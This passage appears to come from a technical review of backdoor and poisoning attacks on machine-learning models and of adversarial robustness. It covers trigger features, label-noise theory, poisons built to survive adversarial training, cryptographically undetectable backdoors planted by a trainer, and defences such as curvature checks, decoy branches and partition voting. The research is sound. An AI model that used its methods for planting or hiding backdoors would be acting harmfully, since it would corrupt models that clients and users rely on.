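Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a backdoor trigger is just another feature of the training data, and that nobody can distinguish it from a natural one without further assumptions. They give two examples from ImageNet. In the first, they pasted pictures of hats onto some of the cat photographs, which made the images unusual but still plausible and correctly labelled. The trained model then leaned towards "cat" whenever they added a hat to another image. In the second, they left the training set unchanged. Adding a small tennis ball to a photograph was enough to make an ordinary model answer "tennis ball", as a planted trigger would.

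In Seddik and Seddik's model, the poisoned training set has three clouds of data points, the third being a small group labelled "ship" at μ + αv. An honest dataset could contain the same three clouds if a few real ships happened to look like frogs with an extra mark. The two datasets would be identical, but a learner would be right to use the mark only in the honest case.

Every defence therefore relies on an assumption that an attacker can try to break. Some defences assume that poisoned images stand apart in feature space, and attackers have designed poisons that do not. Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, so a large trigger such as a hat violates its assumption. Other defences assume that training on poisoned images does not help a model classify clean ones. This assumption fails when the poisons are correctly labelled and the model can still learn something about their class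 from them.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be a model's average performance on examples with a given feature when exactly k other examples with that feature were in its training set. The feature's strength is the gain from one more:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

To estimate strengths without knowing the trigger, they trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10 and measured how each training image affected the networks' predictions on every other image. They then searched for groups of images that strongly supported one another. In one test, the trigger cut accuracy to 20%. After they removed the 10% of images that appeared most often in these groups and retrained, accuracy on triggered images rose to 85%, about the same as on clean ones. Accuracy on triggered images after retraining was above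 83% in all eight of their settings.

The assumption held at first in only seven of the eight attacks. The eighth poisoned 5% of the images and mislabelled them. Half of those poisoned images were enough for the model to learn the trigger so thoroughly that adding another made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% subsets solved the problem.

Khaddaj and colleagues reply that a natural feature stronger than the trigger would itself make a better backdoor, so a defence has no reason to single out the planted one. This is sensible if the concern is what an attacker could do to the model at test time. It is less helpful for finding out whether the data have been tampered with, because the method could flag unaltered photographs of tennis balls.

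## Does corrupted training data make a network easier to fool?

Wrong labels in the training data can make a network vulnerable to adversarial examples, even when they hardly affect its accuracy. Nakkiran demonstrated this with a simple task whose images contain no faint features to exploit. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph and is either all white (every colour value is 1) or all black (every value is −1), with random noise of at most 0.1 added to each value. One label in ten is wrong.

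Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 images, some of them mislabelled, that a simple rule can classify. The rule adds up an image's colour values and checks the sign of the total, and it gets every image right even if an attacker moves each value by up to 0.9. Once the network had fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, changing each value by 0.01 was enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network, because the network learns the simple rule first and memorises the wrong labels later.

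The pixel noise matters as much as the wrong labels, because without it all white images would be identical and no network could label some of them differently from the rest.

### Why wrong labels make the function steep

Suppose the network should output a score of 1 for images labelled "white" and −1 for images labelled "black". A white image and a black one are about 111 apart in Euclidean distance, so the score can change by 2 between them with an average slope of only 0.018. Two white images are typically 4.5 apart. If one of them is mislabelled, fitting both labels requires an average slope of 0.44, about 25 times as steep.

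Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a general version. The Lipschitz constant of a function is its steepest slope anywhere. If a model with p parameters fits n training examples of d numbers each more closely than the noise in their labels should allow, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of order

√(nd/p)

The proof assumes that the labels contain some noise, that the parameter values are not enormous, and that the inputs are spread out so that any smooth function is nearly constant on most of them. A model can avoid the law's limit by having around nd parameters, enough to fit even wrong labels smoothly, or by stopping training when its error reaches the noise level, as Nakkiran's robust network did.

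*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removed the limit on the size of the parameters for networks with one hidden layer. If such a network has m ReLU neurons, its steepest slope is at least of order √(n/m), up to a logarithmic factor.

Both laws concern the function's steepest point. A function can be steep in a few places and almost flat elsewhere, so the laws don't determine how many test inputs an attacker can exploit.

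### How accuracy hides the damage

In linear regression, the harm to ordinary inputs and the harm under attack separate cleanly. Let θ be the true weights and θ̂ the fitted ones. The largest error that an attacker can cause at x with a perturbation of length ε is

|x · (θ̂ − θ)| + ε‖θ̂‖

The first term is the ordinary error and the second is the attacker's contribution. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) studies models with so many dimensions that they can absorb label noise in directions that hardly matter for a typical new input. As the training set grows, the first term shrinks towards zero while ‖θ̂‖ grows without limit. The vulnerability comes from fitting the noise, because if the labels contain no noise, θ̂ is a projection of θ and cannot be longer than θ, so the model stays robust even though it still fits its data exactly.

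Hao and Zhang proved a similar result for very wide two-layer networks whose weights barely move during training. They also showed that, under some further conditions, penalizing large weights cannot keep both kinds of error small in the linear model. Adversarial training may do better. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) proves that linear classifiers trained this way can overfit noisy data and still come close to the best possible error, with or without an attack, as long as the perturbations are moderate.

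Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, found the same gap in neural networks. They made 4,000 training images by adding random noise to one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1, then flipped some of the labels. When the pixel noise was large, the network memorised the wrong labels, and over a range of label-noise rates its error under attack jumped while its test error stayed near zero. When the pixel noise was small, the network could not fit the wrong labels and remained robust. In feature space, most of the adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images, so an altered 0 ended up near a 0 that the network had learned to call a 1.

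On MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, the error under attack also rose much faster than the ordinary test error as the labels got worse. In another test, Sanyal and colleagues gave 15% of the images random labels. An ordinary network fitted all of them, while an adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. But about 9,000 images had random labels, so the second network must still have learned most of the wrong labels.

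### A law of adversarial risk

Adversarial risk is the share of inputs for which some change within the budget ε produces a wrong answer. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, proved a lower bound on it that holds for every kind of model. Let N be the number of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover all possible inputs, and let each training label be flipped independently with probability η. If the number of training examples satisfies

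n ≥ (8N/η) log(2N/q)

then with probability at least 1 − q, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an adversarial risk of at least 1/4. The theorem assumes two classes and inputs from a bounded region. An earlier theorem by Sanyal and colleagues also required the data to be concentrated in balls that each contain a single class, which real images may not satisfy.

The proof uses balls in which any two points are at most ε apart. If a ball contains plenty of inputs from one class, a large training set will almost certainly include one of them with the wrong label. The classifier has learned that wrong label, so an attacker can get any other input of that class in the ball misclassified by moving it onto the mislabeled point.

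In Nakkiran's example, two balls, one for white images and one for black, cover all the images when the budget is 0.2 per colour value. The formula then requires about 960 training images for 99% certainty, and he used 10,000. The actual risk at this budget is total, because every white image is within 0.2 of every mislabelled white one. But the ResNet-18 failed at a budget of 0.01, where covering the images takes about 10^3997 balls, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee there. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the theorem would need around 10^784 images to explain the effect of label noise on MNIST at a budget of 0.2.

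No one can prove a much better bound without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal describe data on a sphere in d dimensions for which some classifier fits 1.01^d noisy examples and is still robust almost everywhere. The training points are far apart, so the classifier can fit each mislabelled one by giving the wrong answer only in a small region around it.

Trained networks evidently misclassify larger regions than they have to. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate how this can happen, using data on a line in a plane. Their classifier misclassifies a T-shaped region around a mislabelled point, with a thin stem touching the line at that point and a wide bar just above it. It classifies test points on the line correctly, but a small push upwards moves many of them into the bar. If photographs also occupy only a small part of pixel space, training does little to correct a network's answers in the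 unoccupied part next to them. This plausibly explains the gap, though there is still no general theorem for ordinary networks.

### Random errors, human errors and chosen poison

Flipping labels at random weakens a model in many places at once, and anyone who can compute an adversarial example can exploit these weaknesses. The attacker needs neither a target nor a model for crafting the poisoned data, and the flips don't plant a particular wrong answer or a trigger. Sanyal and colleagues regard this as a security threat in its own right, because a victim who checks only test accuracy may not notice the damage.

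Choosing carefully which labels to flip helps an attacker less than one might expect. Paleka and Sanyal compared random label flips with the most harmful placement of mislabelled points at the same noise rate. Random flips cause at least half as much adversarial risk if the perturbation budget is doubled and the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor. This comparison concerns attacks that weaken the model in general, and an attacker who wants a particular answer for one photograph still has to design the poisoned data.

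Human labelling mistakes reduce robustness less than random ones. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 labelled by a majority vote of three people, which left about 9% and 40% of the labels wrong, respectively. On both datasets, these networks were more robust than networks trained with the same rate of random errors, and on CIFAR-10 the network was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. People tend to mislabel unusual images. A wrong label on an unusual image makes few test images easier to attack, because few are close to it.

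### Looking for poison in the curvature

If poison makes a model sensitive, a defender could try to detect the poison by measuring sensitivity. One measure is input curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the input changes. The input Hessian, a table of second derivatives with a row and a column for every colour value, describes this curvature in full. The defender can use it to compute the direction in which the loss curves most.

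Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, derived the effect of a backdoor on this curvature in kernel regression. This model predicts with a weighted sum of the similarities k(x, xᵢ) between an input and the training items, and it describes very wide networks. Suppose the attacker adds a tight cluster of mislabelled poisons around a point z, and later presents a test input x₀ that carries the trigger. If the poisons shift the model's output at x₀ by Δ, they also add curvature along a single direction, of size

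R Δ², where R = ‖∇k(x₀, z)‖² / k(x₀, z)²

An attack with twice the effect therefore leaves four times the curvature, which should make strong attacks easy to find. But the curvature also depends on R. For a similarity that falls with distance r as exp(−r²/2ℓ²), R equals r²/ℓ⁴. If ℓ is 1 and the poisons are at distance 1 from the triggered input, R is 1. If they are at distance 0.1, R is 0.01, and an equally effective attack leaves a hundredth of the curvature. The poisons raise a bump in the function, and the triggered input is then close to the top, where the function is high but nearly level. (The formula covers only the curvature that comes from the slope. The top of the bump is itself curved, but about equally in every direction, so no single direction gives the trigger away.)

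Poisons can hide this way only if the model represents them almost identically to the triggered test input, whether or not they resemble clean data. Granziol found signs of this in a CIFAR-10 network with 1% of its training data poisoned. In feature space, the average of each of the other nine classes was 5.1 to 6.2 away from the target class's average. Adding the trigger reduced these distances to between 1.1 and 1.8.

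Granziol also trained 110-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with increasing amounts of poison. The attack began to succeed before the trigger became visible in the direction of greatest curvature. With more poison, that direction looked like a noisy picture of the trigger, although in some runs the trigger later moved to the direction of second- or third-greatest curvature. Finding such a picture is good reason to suspect poison, but finding none is only weak evidence that the data is clean. Poison can't go undetected this way in a linear model, because the model's R does not shrink as the poisons approach the triggered input.

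### Weaknesses planted by a dishonest trainer

A party that controls the whole training run can hide a weakness much better than a poisoner can. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* considers a company that trains a model for a client and keeps a secret key, which lets it change the model's answer on any input by altering the input slightly. The paper proves two kinds of undetectability, each under an assumption from cryptography or complexity theory.

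| What the client can inspect | Which models | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's answers | Any classifier | One-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| All the weights and training data | Two types of network with one hidden layer of random features | For one type, certain problems about high-dimensional lattices are hard; for the other, finding a small hidden pattern in random data is hard |

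In the first case, nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the tampered model and the original differ, and seeing some altered inputs does not help them make new ones. In the second, the company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a client who verified every other step of the training would still miss the tampering.

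Undetectable tampering limits what an outside auditor can establish. Suppose a training method always produces robust models, and an auditor has an efficient test that passes robust models and fails fragile ones. The test would then distinguish an honestly trained model from a tampered one that has an adversarial example at every input, which contradicts the proof that the tampering is undetectable. So no such test can exist for an auditor who has only the access that the proof covers.

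The argument is weaker for the lattice-based networks than it first appears. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) notes that an outsider without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples for these networks than the company's. The networks the company did not tamper with must therefore be easy to fool too, or the same search would reveal which ones it had tampered with. The paper also extends undetectable backdoor planting to a class of deep networks, but the weakness there is that very different inputs get almost the same output.

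A client may be able to remove a weakness from a model without detecting it. One method is to average the model's answers over random changes to an input, but this works only if the changes are larger than the company's perturbation, and a company that expects this defence can corrupt the model's answers for all inputs near the original. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (*Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, 2024) instead query the model at random inputs that each look ordinary, and work out the correct answer from the results. Their proofs require the true labels to follow a fairly simple rule, such as one close to linear, which is a strong assumption for photographs.

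Someone who can only poison the data cannot hide a trigger this securely. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors in which the rule for recognising triggers reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned data. If a model can learn the rule from those labels, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it. Kaneko tested both cases on four language models, using rules that depended on a secret key. With an easy rule, the attacker's models recognised triggers with 86–94% accuracy and the defender's with 85–93%. With a hard rule, both did no better than guessing. However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, which a careful attacker will try to keep rare.

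## Does a defence against one attack work against the other?

Adversarial training, the standard defence against adversarial examples, also undoes poisoning when the poisoner makes only small changes to the training images. But when the poisoner plants a visible trigger, adversarial training can make the attack more successful.

### Why adversarial training undoes small poisons

As mentioned earlier, a clean image lies within the budget of its poisoned version, so a victim who trains adversarially on the second also learns to classify the first. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, turned this into a bound. If a poisoner changes x to x′ and moves no colour value by more than ε, then

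L(θ, x, y) ≤ max L(θ, x′ + δ, y), with the maximum taken over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The inequality holds because the maximum is taken over a set of perturbations that includes δ = x − x′. Averaged over the data, a network's loss on clean images is therefore at most its adversarial loss on the poisoned ones. The victim can reduce that adversarial loss without seeing a clean image.

In the earlier toy example, an attack with a budget of 0.25 on a poisoned training frog would raise the faint number b from −0.15 to 0.1, recreating the clean frog. Adversarial training therefore exposes the victim's mistake and corrects it.

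The bound applies to any network and any poison, provided that the victim's budget is at least as large as the poisoner's and that training makes the adversarial loss on the poisoned data small.

Tao and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

| Poison in the training set | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
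|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62% | 85.18% |
| Noise from the autoencoder method of Feng, Cai and Zhou | 15.76% | 82.84% |
| Perturbations towards another class | 15.70% | 84.18% |
| Perturbations towards the image's own class | 61.35% | 86.74% |
| One perturbation per class, towards another class | 9.40% | 86.37% |
| One perturbation per class, towards the same class | 13.58% | 83.18% |
| One random pattern per class | 10.12% | 84.57% |

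Training with random noise instead of PGD perturbations barely helped, with an accuracy of 17.32% against poisons that perturbed images towards another class. The victim can also use smaller perturbations than the bound requires. When the poisons had a Euclidean budget of 0.5, the best budget for the victim was about 0.25 against perturbations computed image by image, 0.4 against perturbations shared by a whole class, and 0.1 against random patterns.

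Other defences do much worse than adversarial training against poisons of this kind. Fowl and colleagues tested seven defences against their permuted poisons, and adversarial training restored accuracy to 83.01%. The next best was differentially private training, which limits the influence of each image and adds noise to the gradients, at 24.61%. Blurring the images, adding noise to them, and three methods that mix or cut out parts of images all left accuracy below 16%.

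In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) studied how adversarial training changes the features of a two-layer network whose inputs each combine a few elements from a large dictionary. Ordinary gradient descent gives every neuron a useful feature plus a small amount of nearly everything else in the dictionary, which they call a dense mixture. A clean input contains too few elements to affect the mixture much, but an attacker can change all the dictionary elements slightly at once. They proved that the mixture makes the network vulnerable to such attacks even with unlimited training data, and that adversarial training removes it while keeping most of each feature. In deep networks trained on CIFAR-10, most neurons' weights before and after adversarial training had a cosine similarity above about 0.8.

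### The price in accuracy

The main drawback of adversarial training is that it lowers accuracy on clean data, from 94.62% to 85.18% in the first row of the table. Someone who uses it as a precaution loses that accuracy if nobody has poisoned the data. A variant with milder perturbations reached 87.43% on clean data and between 84% and 89% on the poisoned sets. The loss is larger on ImageNet, where Fowl and colleagues cite a fall from 76.13% to 47.91% for a ResNet-50. Adversarial training also takes several times as long as standard training, because every training step includes an attack. These figures date from 2021 or earlier.

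A company whose data are entirely poisoned would accept the loss of accuracy that adversarial training causes. A company with a modest amount of clean data may do better without adversarial training, since training on 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images alone gave 82% accuracy.

### Poisons made to survive adversarial training

Researchers soon began to design poisons to work against adversarial training. In *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, Wang, Wang and Wang (2021) reasoned that earlier poisons fail because they are crafted with ordinarily trained models and so contain mostly non-robust features, which adversarial training discards.

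1. They trained the crafting model adversarially, so that its perturbations contain robust features.
2. They pushed every image of a class towards the same other class. Random targets had almost no effect, because the victim then finds no consistent link between a feature and a wrong label.
3. They started the crafting model from random weights and trained it alongside the poisons, so that it resembled the victim more closely than a finished model would.

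They also allowed changes of up to 32/255, four times the usual budget. On CIFAR-10, the poisons cut an adversarially trained victim's accuracy on clean images from 85.14% to 56.52%, and its accuracy under PGD attack from 51.71% to 0.57%. With the same budget, Fowl and colleagues' poisons left accuracy at 78.83% on clean images and 47.89% under attack. Huang and colleagues' error-minimising noise also damaged robustness badly, leaving accuracy at 73.42% on clean images and 13.34% under attack.

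These results are consistent with the bound. A victim who trains with a budget of 8/255 has no guarantee against changes of 32/255, and matching the attacker's budget would reduce accuracy far more. The larger changes are also easier to see, which is a drawback for someone who wants to protect photographs without spoiling them. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* takes a related approach, using noise meant to keep the loss low even after the victim adds their own perturbations.

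### When robustness helps a backdoor

In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) pasted a small sticker onto 5% of the training images, all from the target class and correctly labelled. They trained one network normally and another adversarially. The table gives the attack success rate.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
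| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% |

With only 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the backdoor success rate rose from 15.2% to 88.9%. Even with a single-pixel trigger, it rose from 31.1% to 69.8%. Penalizing the slope of the loss with respect to the input had the same effect, with backdoor success rising from 45% to 99% as the penalty grew.

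A sticker can change a pixel by a hundred levels or more, so a perturbation of eight levels cannot hide it. This makes the sticker a robust feature, and in the poisoned data it always appears with the target label. Adversarial training removes the faint features that compete with it. Turner and colleagues did something similar when they strengthened correctly labelled backdoors by adding adversarial perturbations to the poisoned images. A victim who trains adversarially adds such perturbations at every step, so the attacker doesn't have to.

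The NeurIPS meta-reviewer of the paper (2020) questioned whether "trade-off" was the best description and suggested a narrower one, that robust models rely on different features and therefore pick up triggers that consistently appear with a class. This fits later results better because the outcome then depends on the trigger and on which input changes the victim trains the model to resist.

*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested ordinary and spatial adversarial training against different backdoor triggers. With a checkerboard patch as the trigger on CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate rose with the perturbation budget used in ordinary training, reaching 100% at 12/255. At 16/255 it fell almost to zero, but accuracy on clean images was then only about 70%. Spatial adversarial training, which shifts pixels slightly and so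 distorts the patch, worked better. It did not stop an attack whose trigger was a faint picture blended over the whole image, but ordinary adversarial training with a small budget did.

| Trigger | Training | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Ordinary | 100% | 94.8% |
| Patch | Adversarial shifts of pixels | 3.0% | 84.2% |
| Patch | Random shifts of pixels | 45.0% | 83.7% |
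| Blended picture | Ordinary | 98.5% | 94.5% |
| Blended picture | Adversarial, 4/255 | 4.6% | 87.2% |
| Blended picture | Random noise | 56.9% | 86.9% |

A victim does not know which trigger to expect, so Gao and colleagues combined the two kinds of perturbation. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the average success rate fell from 97% to 2.4%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 94% to 82%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy dropped by about 20 percentage points, and one blended trigger still worked 23% of the time.

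The argument of Tao and colleagues also covers these cases, because it does not require the changes to be small. The victim needs to train against a set of perturbations that includes the attacker's. They demonstrated this on images that place a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, with both indicating the class. Ordinary networks used only the digit, and adversarial training with a budget of 0.3 on every pixel did not change this. When adversarial training instead allowed any change to the digit and none to the photograph, the network learned to use the photograph. With the digits shuffled at test time, its accuracy was 91.2%, compared with 49.1% for the ordinary network. However, Tao and colleagues knew where the shortcut was, which the victim of a backdoor usually does not.

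Other experiments have had mixed results. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) describes one in which a backdoor succeeded every time after ordinary training but at most 5% of the time after adversarial training. With 5% of the data poisoned, the adversarially trained network misclassified 7% of its training images, compared with 1% for the ordinary one, so it probably had not learned most of the poisoned ones. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) proves that, under certain assumptions, adversarial training can reveal a backdoor, but leaves open how far this applies to deep networks. By contrast, *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes a backdoor whose trigger is a special kind of adversarial perturbation. Adversarial training made three CIFAR-10 networks more robust to PGD but did not lower this backdoor's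 success rate.

### Training against simulated poisons

Ordinary adversarial training prepares a network for altered test images. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) adapted it to poisoning by simulating a poisoning attack during training instead of a test-time attack.

1. Split the batch of images at random, so that about three quarters act as poisons and the rest as targets.
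2. Pick a wrong label for the targets, namely the most common label among the poisons.
3. Perturb the poisons with five steps of gradient matching, so that they imitate mislabelled targets.
4. Train on the poisons and the targets together, all with their correct labels.

The victim can compute the attack against the network's current weights, whereas a real poisoner must guess how the network will develop. Five steps are therefore enough, where the original attack used 250.

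This defence cut the success rate of gradient matching against a network trained from scratch from 90% to zero in 20 trials. It also cut MetaPoison's success rate from 69.5% to 10%, although the victim had trained only against gradient matching. The attackers knew about the defence and used it when training the models they crafted the poisons with. The margins of error are wide with 20 trials, but the drops are far larger.

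Geiping and colleagues examined the features of a defended network and found that poisons designed to collide with the target no longer gathered around it. The network classified the few that did come close as members of the target's class, contrary to their training labels, as if they were mislabelled images of that class.

The next table compares defences when the victim retrains only the last layer. The attack is Bullseye Polytope, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and a budget of 16/255.

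| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.0% | 8 min |
| Nearest neighbours | 75% | 91.9% | 3 h 29 min |
| Spectral outliers | 0% | 92.1% | 9 min |
| Differentially private training, most noise | 85% | 69.8% | 8 min |
| Adversarial training, 8/255 | 5% | 77.8% | 42 min |
| Simulated poisons, half the batch | 70% | 89.8% | 35 min |
| Simulated poisons, three quarters of the batch | 10% | 88.6% | 40 min |

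Training against simulated poisons reduces accuracy much less than training against adversarial examples does. But a simple filter does better than both here, because so many poisons collide with one target that they are easy to find. Training against simulated poisons protected a network trained from scratch much better than filters did against gradient matching, where the poisons do not collide with the target.

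The approach also works on patches, if the simulated patches are varied enough. A trigger of 4 by 4 pixels on 5% of the training images succeeded 70% of the time when it was a noisy checkerboard and 80% when it was a browser's logo. Training with random noise patches cut the checkerboard's success rate to 30%, but the logo's only to 66%. Pasting in pieces of other training images, a standard form of data augmentation called CutMix, cut both rates to about 26% with almost no loss of accuracy. CutMix was also one of the defences that failed against the poisons made by Fowl and colleagues, which left a network trained with it at 10% accuracy.

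### Looking for poisons in feature space

*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a filter that tries to remove poisons before training. It was built for feature collision, in which a frog picture has the features of the target airplane. The filter compares each training image with its k nearest neighbours in feature space and discards the image if its label is not the most common one among them. A poisoned frog has mostly airplanes for neighbours, so the filter discards it. If there are n poisons, they can be one another's neighbours and share a label, so k should be more than 2n to keep them in the minority.

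With k = 5,000, the filter removed 799 of 800 poisons and 0.6% of the clean images, and none of the attacks succeeded afterwards. Against Convex Polytope, it removed nearly all the poisons and 4.3% of the clean images. The result in the table above is much weaker, so performance depends heavily on the attack and the set-up.

Spectral detection looks for a whole group of poisons. It subtracts the class average from the features of every image with a given label, finds the direction v in which these features vary most, and scores each image by

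[(φ(x) − class average) · v]²

The defence flags the images with the highest scores as possibly poisoned. If a share p of a class lies a distance D from the rest, it adds p(1 − p)D² to the variance in that direction. Suppose the clean images have a variance of 1 in every direction and D is 10. A share of 5% then adds 4.75, which makes the direction stand out, but a share of 0.1% adds only about 0.1, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary variation.

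Weng and colleagues tested two such detectors, one of them spectral, on CIFAR-10 backdoors. With mislabelled poisons and ordinary training, the detectors found 82% and 100% of the poisons when these made up 5% of the data, but only 2% and 6% when they made up 0.5%. With correctly labelled poisons and adversarial training, the detectors did no better than chance, finding 50% and 48% of the poisons at the higher share and 5% at the lower one. Each detector discarded as many images as there were poisons, and at the 5% share the poisons made up half of the target class, so discarding images from that class at random would also have found half of them.

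The comparison changes both the labels and the training method, so it does not establish that adversarial training is the cause. The same uncertainty applies to the more encouraging finding that one defence worked better on the adversarially trained networks. This defence reconstructs the trigger from the finished model, as in *Neural Cleanse*, and then trains the model to ignore it. With a complex CIFAR-10 trigger, the attack still succeeded after this defence 1.2% of the time on the adversarially trained networks and 39.3% of the time on the ordinary ones.

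Geiping and colleagues point out that a poisoner can include any filter's measure of oddness in the attack's objective and make poisons that the filter scores as normal.

### Gradient penalties and decoys

For a small Euclidean budget, the loss after the worst perturbation is approximately

L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL(x)‖

Adversarial training acts roughly like a penalty on the slope of the loss with respect to the input. Granziol added a penalty on the squared slope, (κ/2)‖∇ₓL‖², and proved for kernel regression that a larger κ always makes the model fit its training data less closely, whether clean or poisoned. In 110-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a larger penalty reduced both the success of a backdoor and the accuracy on clean images. Random flips and crops did not stop the attack by themselves, but combined with the penalty they forced the attacker to poison far more data. Training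 for five times as long raised both the victim's training accuracy and the attacker's success.

Weng and colleagues had found that a gradient penalty helps the attacker. Granziol's result probably differs because the poisons were mislabelled. To fit a mislabelled poison, the network must change its answer sharply between a clean image and the same image with the trigger, and a gradient penalty discourages such sharp changes. A correctly labelled poison doesn't require this change, so the penalty mainly weakens the faint features that would otherwise compete with the trigger.

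The penalty may also make surviving poisons harder to detect. In the kernel model it widens the distance over which the model treats two inputs as similar, and by Granziol's formula for the curvature that a poison leaves behind, a wider distance means a fainter trace. (The paper draws the opposite conclusion, but its own formulas do not support it.)

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that relies on most triggers being easier to learn than real objects. It adds a small decoy branch to the network, two or three layers deep, that runs from the input straight to the final classifier. Early in training, the decoy learns the trigger faster than the main network. Extra terms in the loss then push the two branches to use different features and give different answers, which keeps the trigger in the decoy. After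 training, the victim deletes the decoy.

The defence needs no clean data and no knowledge of the attack. Against ten backdoor attacks with 10% of the training data poisoned, it reduced attack success to around 1% or less, often to zero. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy on clean images was 89.4% with the defence and 89.8% without it. When the training data was not poisoned, the defence lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Removing any one of the extra terms let at least one complex trigger back into the main network.

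The method assumes that a shallow branch can learn the trigger. Zhu and colleagues expect more meaningful triggers to be harder to trap, and the hat on a cat that Khaddaj and colleagues used as an example may be one of these. Deleting the decoy also does not protect against adversarial examples, because the main network still learns whatever faint features the clean images contain.

### Guarantees from a vote

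The defences so far are supported by experiments, so a new attack can show that they fail. Two methods give proofs, one for adversarial examples and one for poisoning. Both proofs depend on the margin by which one answer wins a vote.

Randomised smoothing protects against adversarial examples. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the test input many times, classifies every noisy copy with the same model, and returns the most common answer. Let p₁ be the probability of the top class under this noise and p₂ that of the runner-up. The answer cannot change for any perturbation whose Euclidean length is below

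R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the two terms are 1.28 and −1.28, and R is 0.64. The reason is that moving the input by a length r shifts Φ⁻¹(p) by at most r/σ. At r = 0.64 the shift is 1.28, which in the worst case brings both probabilities to one half.

The radius is modest. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a total change of length 1.74. To cover a change that large at σ = 0.5, the top class would have to receive more than 99.9% of the noisy votes.

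Partition voting, which Levine and Feizi proposed in 2021, protects against poisoning. The victim divides the training set into separate parts, using a rule that depends only on each item's own content, and trains one model on each part. The models then vote on every test input. Each item an attacker adds lands in only one part, so it can change only one vote. Suppose 150 models answer "airplane" and 60 answer "frog", a gap of 90 votes. Each model that switches from "airplane" to "frog" narrows the gap by two, so the attacker needs 45 switches to force a tie, and the answer is safe against about 45 added items. Altering an existing item can change two votes, because the altered version may land in a different part from the original.

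Smoothing and partition voting both guarantee that a prediction won't change under attacks up to a certain size, which equals half the winning margin divided by the most that one unit of attack can move a vote. For smoothing, attack size is a distance in pixel space and the margin is in standard deviations, while for partition voting they are numbers of training items and models, respectively.

| | Randomised smoothing | Partition voting |
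|---|---|---|
| Voters | One model, on noisy copies of the input | Many models, each with its own training data |
| Guarantee | No short perturbation of this input changes the answer | No small number of poisoned items changes the answer for this input |
| Main cost | The model must cope with heavy noise | Each model sees little data |
| Does not cover | Poisoned training data | Altered test inputs |

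Neither guarantee extends to the other attack. If a backdoored model still responds to a yellow square under moderate noise, it may label nearly all the noisy copies "frog", and smoothing then certifies the attacker's answer. The 210 models in the voting example share no training data, but they may all have learned the same faint features, so one adversarial example could fool most of them. A victim can extend smoothing to training by adding noise to the whole training set and fitting a new model to each noisy copy, which takes one training run per vote.

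Partition voting also needs more models as the attacker's share grows, which leaves less training data for each. Dividing 50,000 images among 210 models gives each about 240, and the vote still tolerates only 45 poisoned images. That is 0.09% of the training set, compared with the 1% poisoned in the gradient-matching experiments.

### One premise behind both attacks

In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2019), Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody derived both attacks from concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces any set that is not extremely rare lies close to almost every point.

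Suppose an object consists of n independent random parts, and measure distance by the number of parts that differ. Let B be any set of objects with total probability μ. Then all but a share γ of objects can be moved into B by replacing at most

√(n/2) · [√ln(1/μ) + √ln(1/γ)]

parts. The number grows only with the square root of n, so it becomes a smaller and smaller share of the whole.

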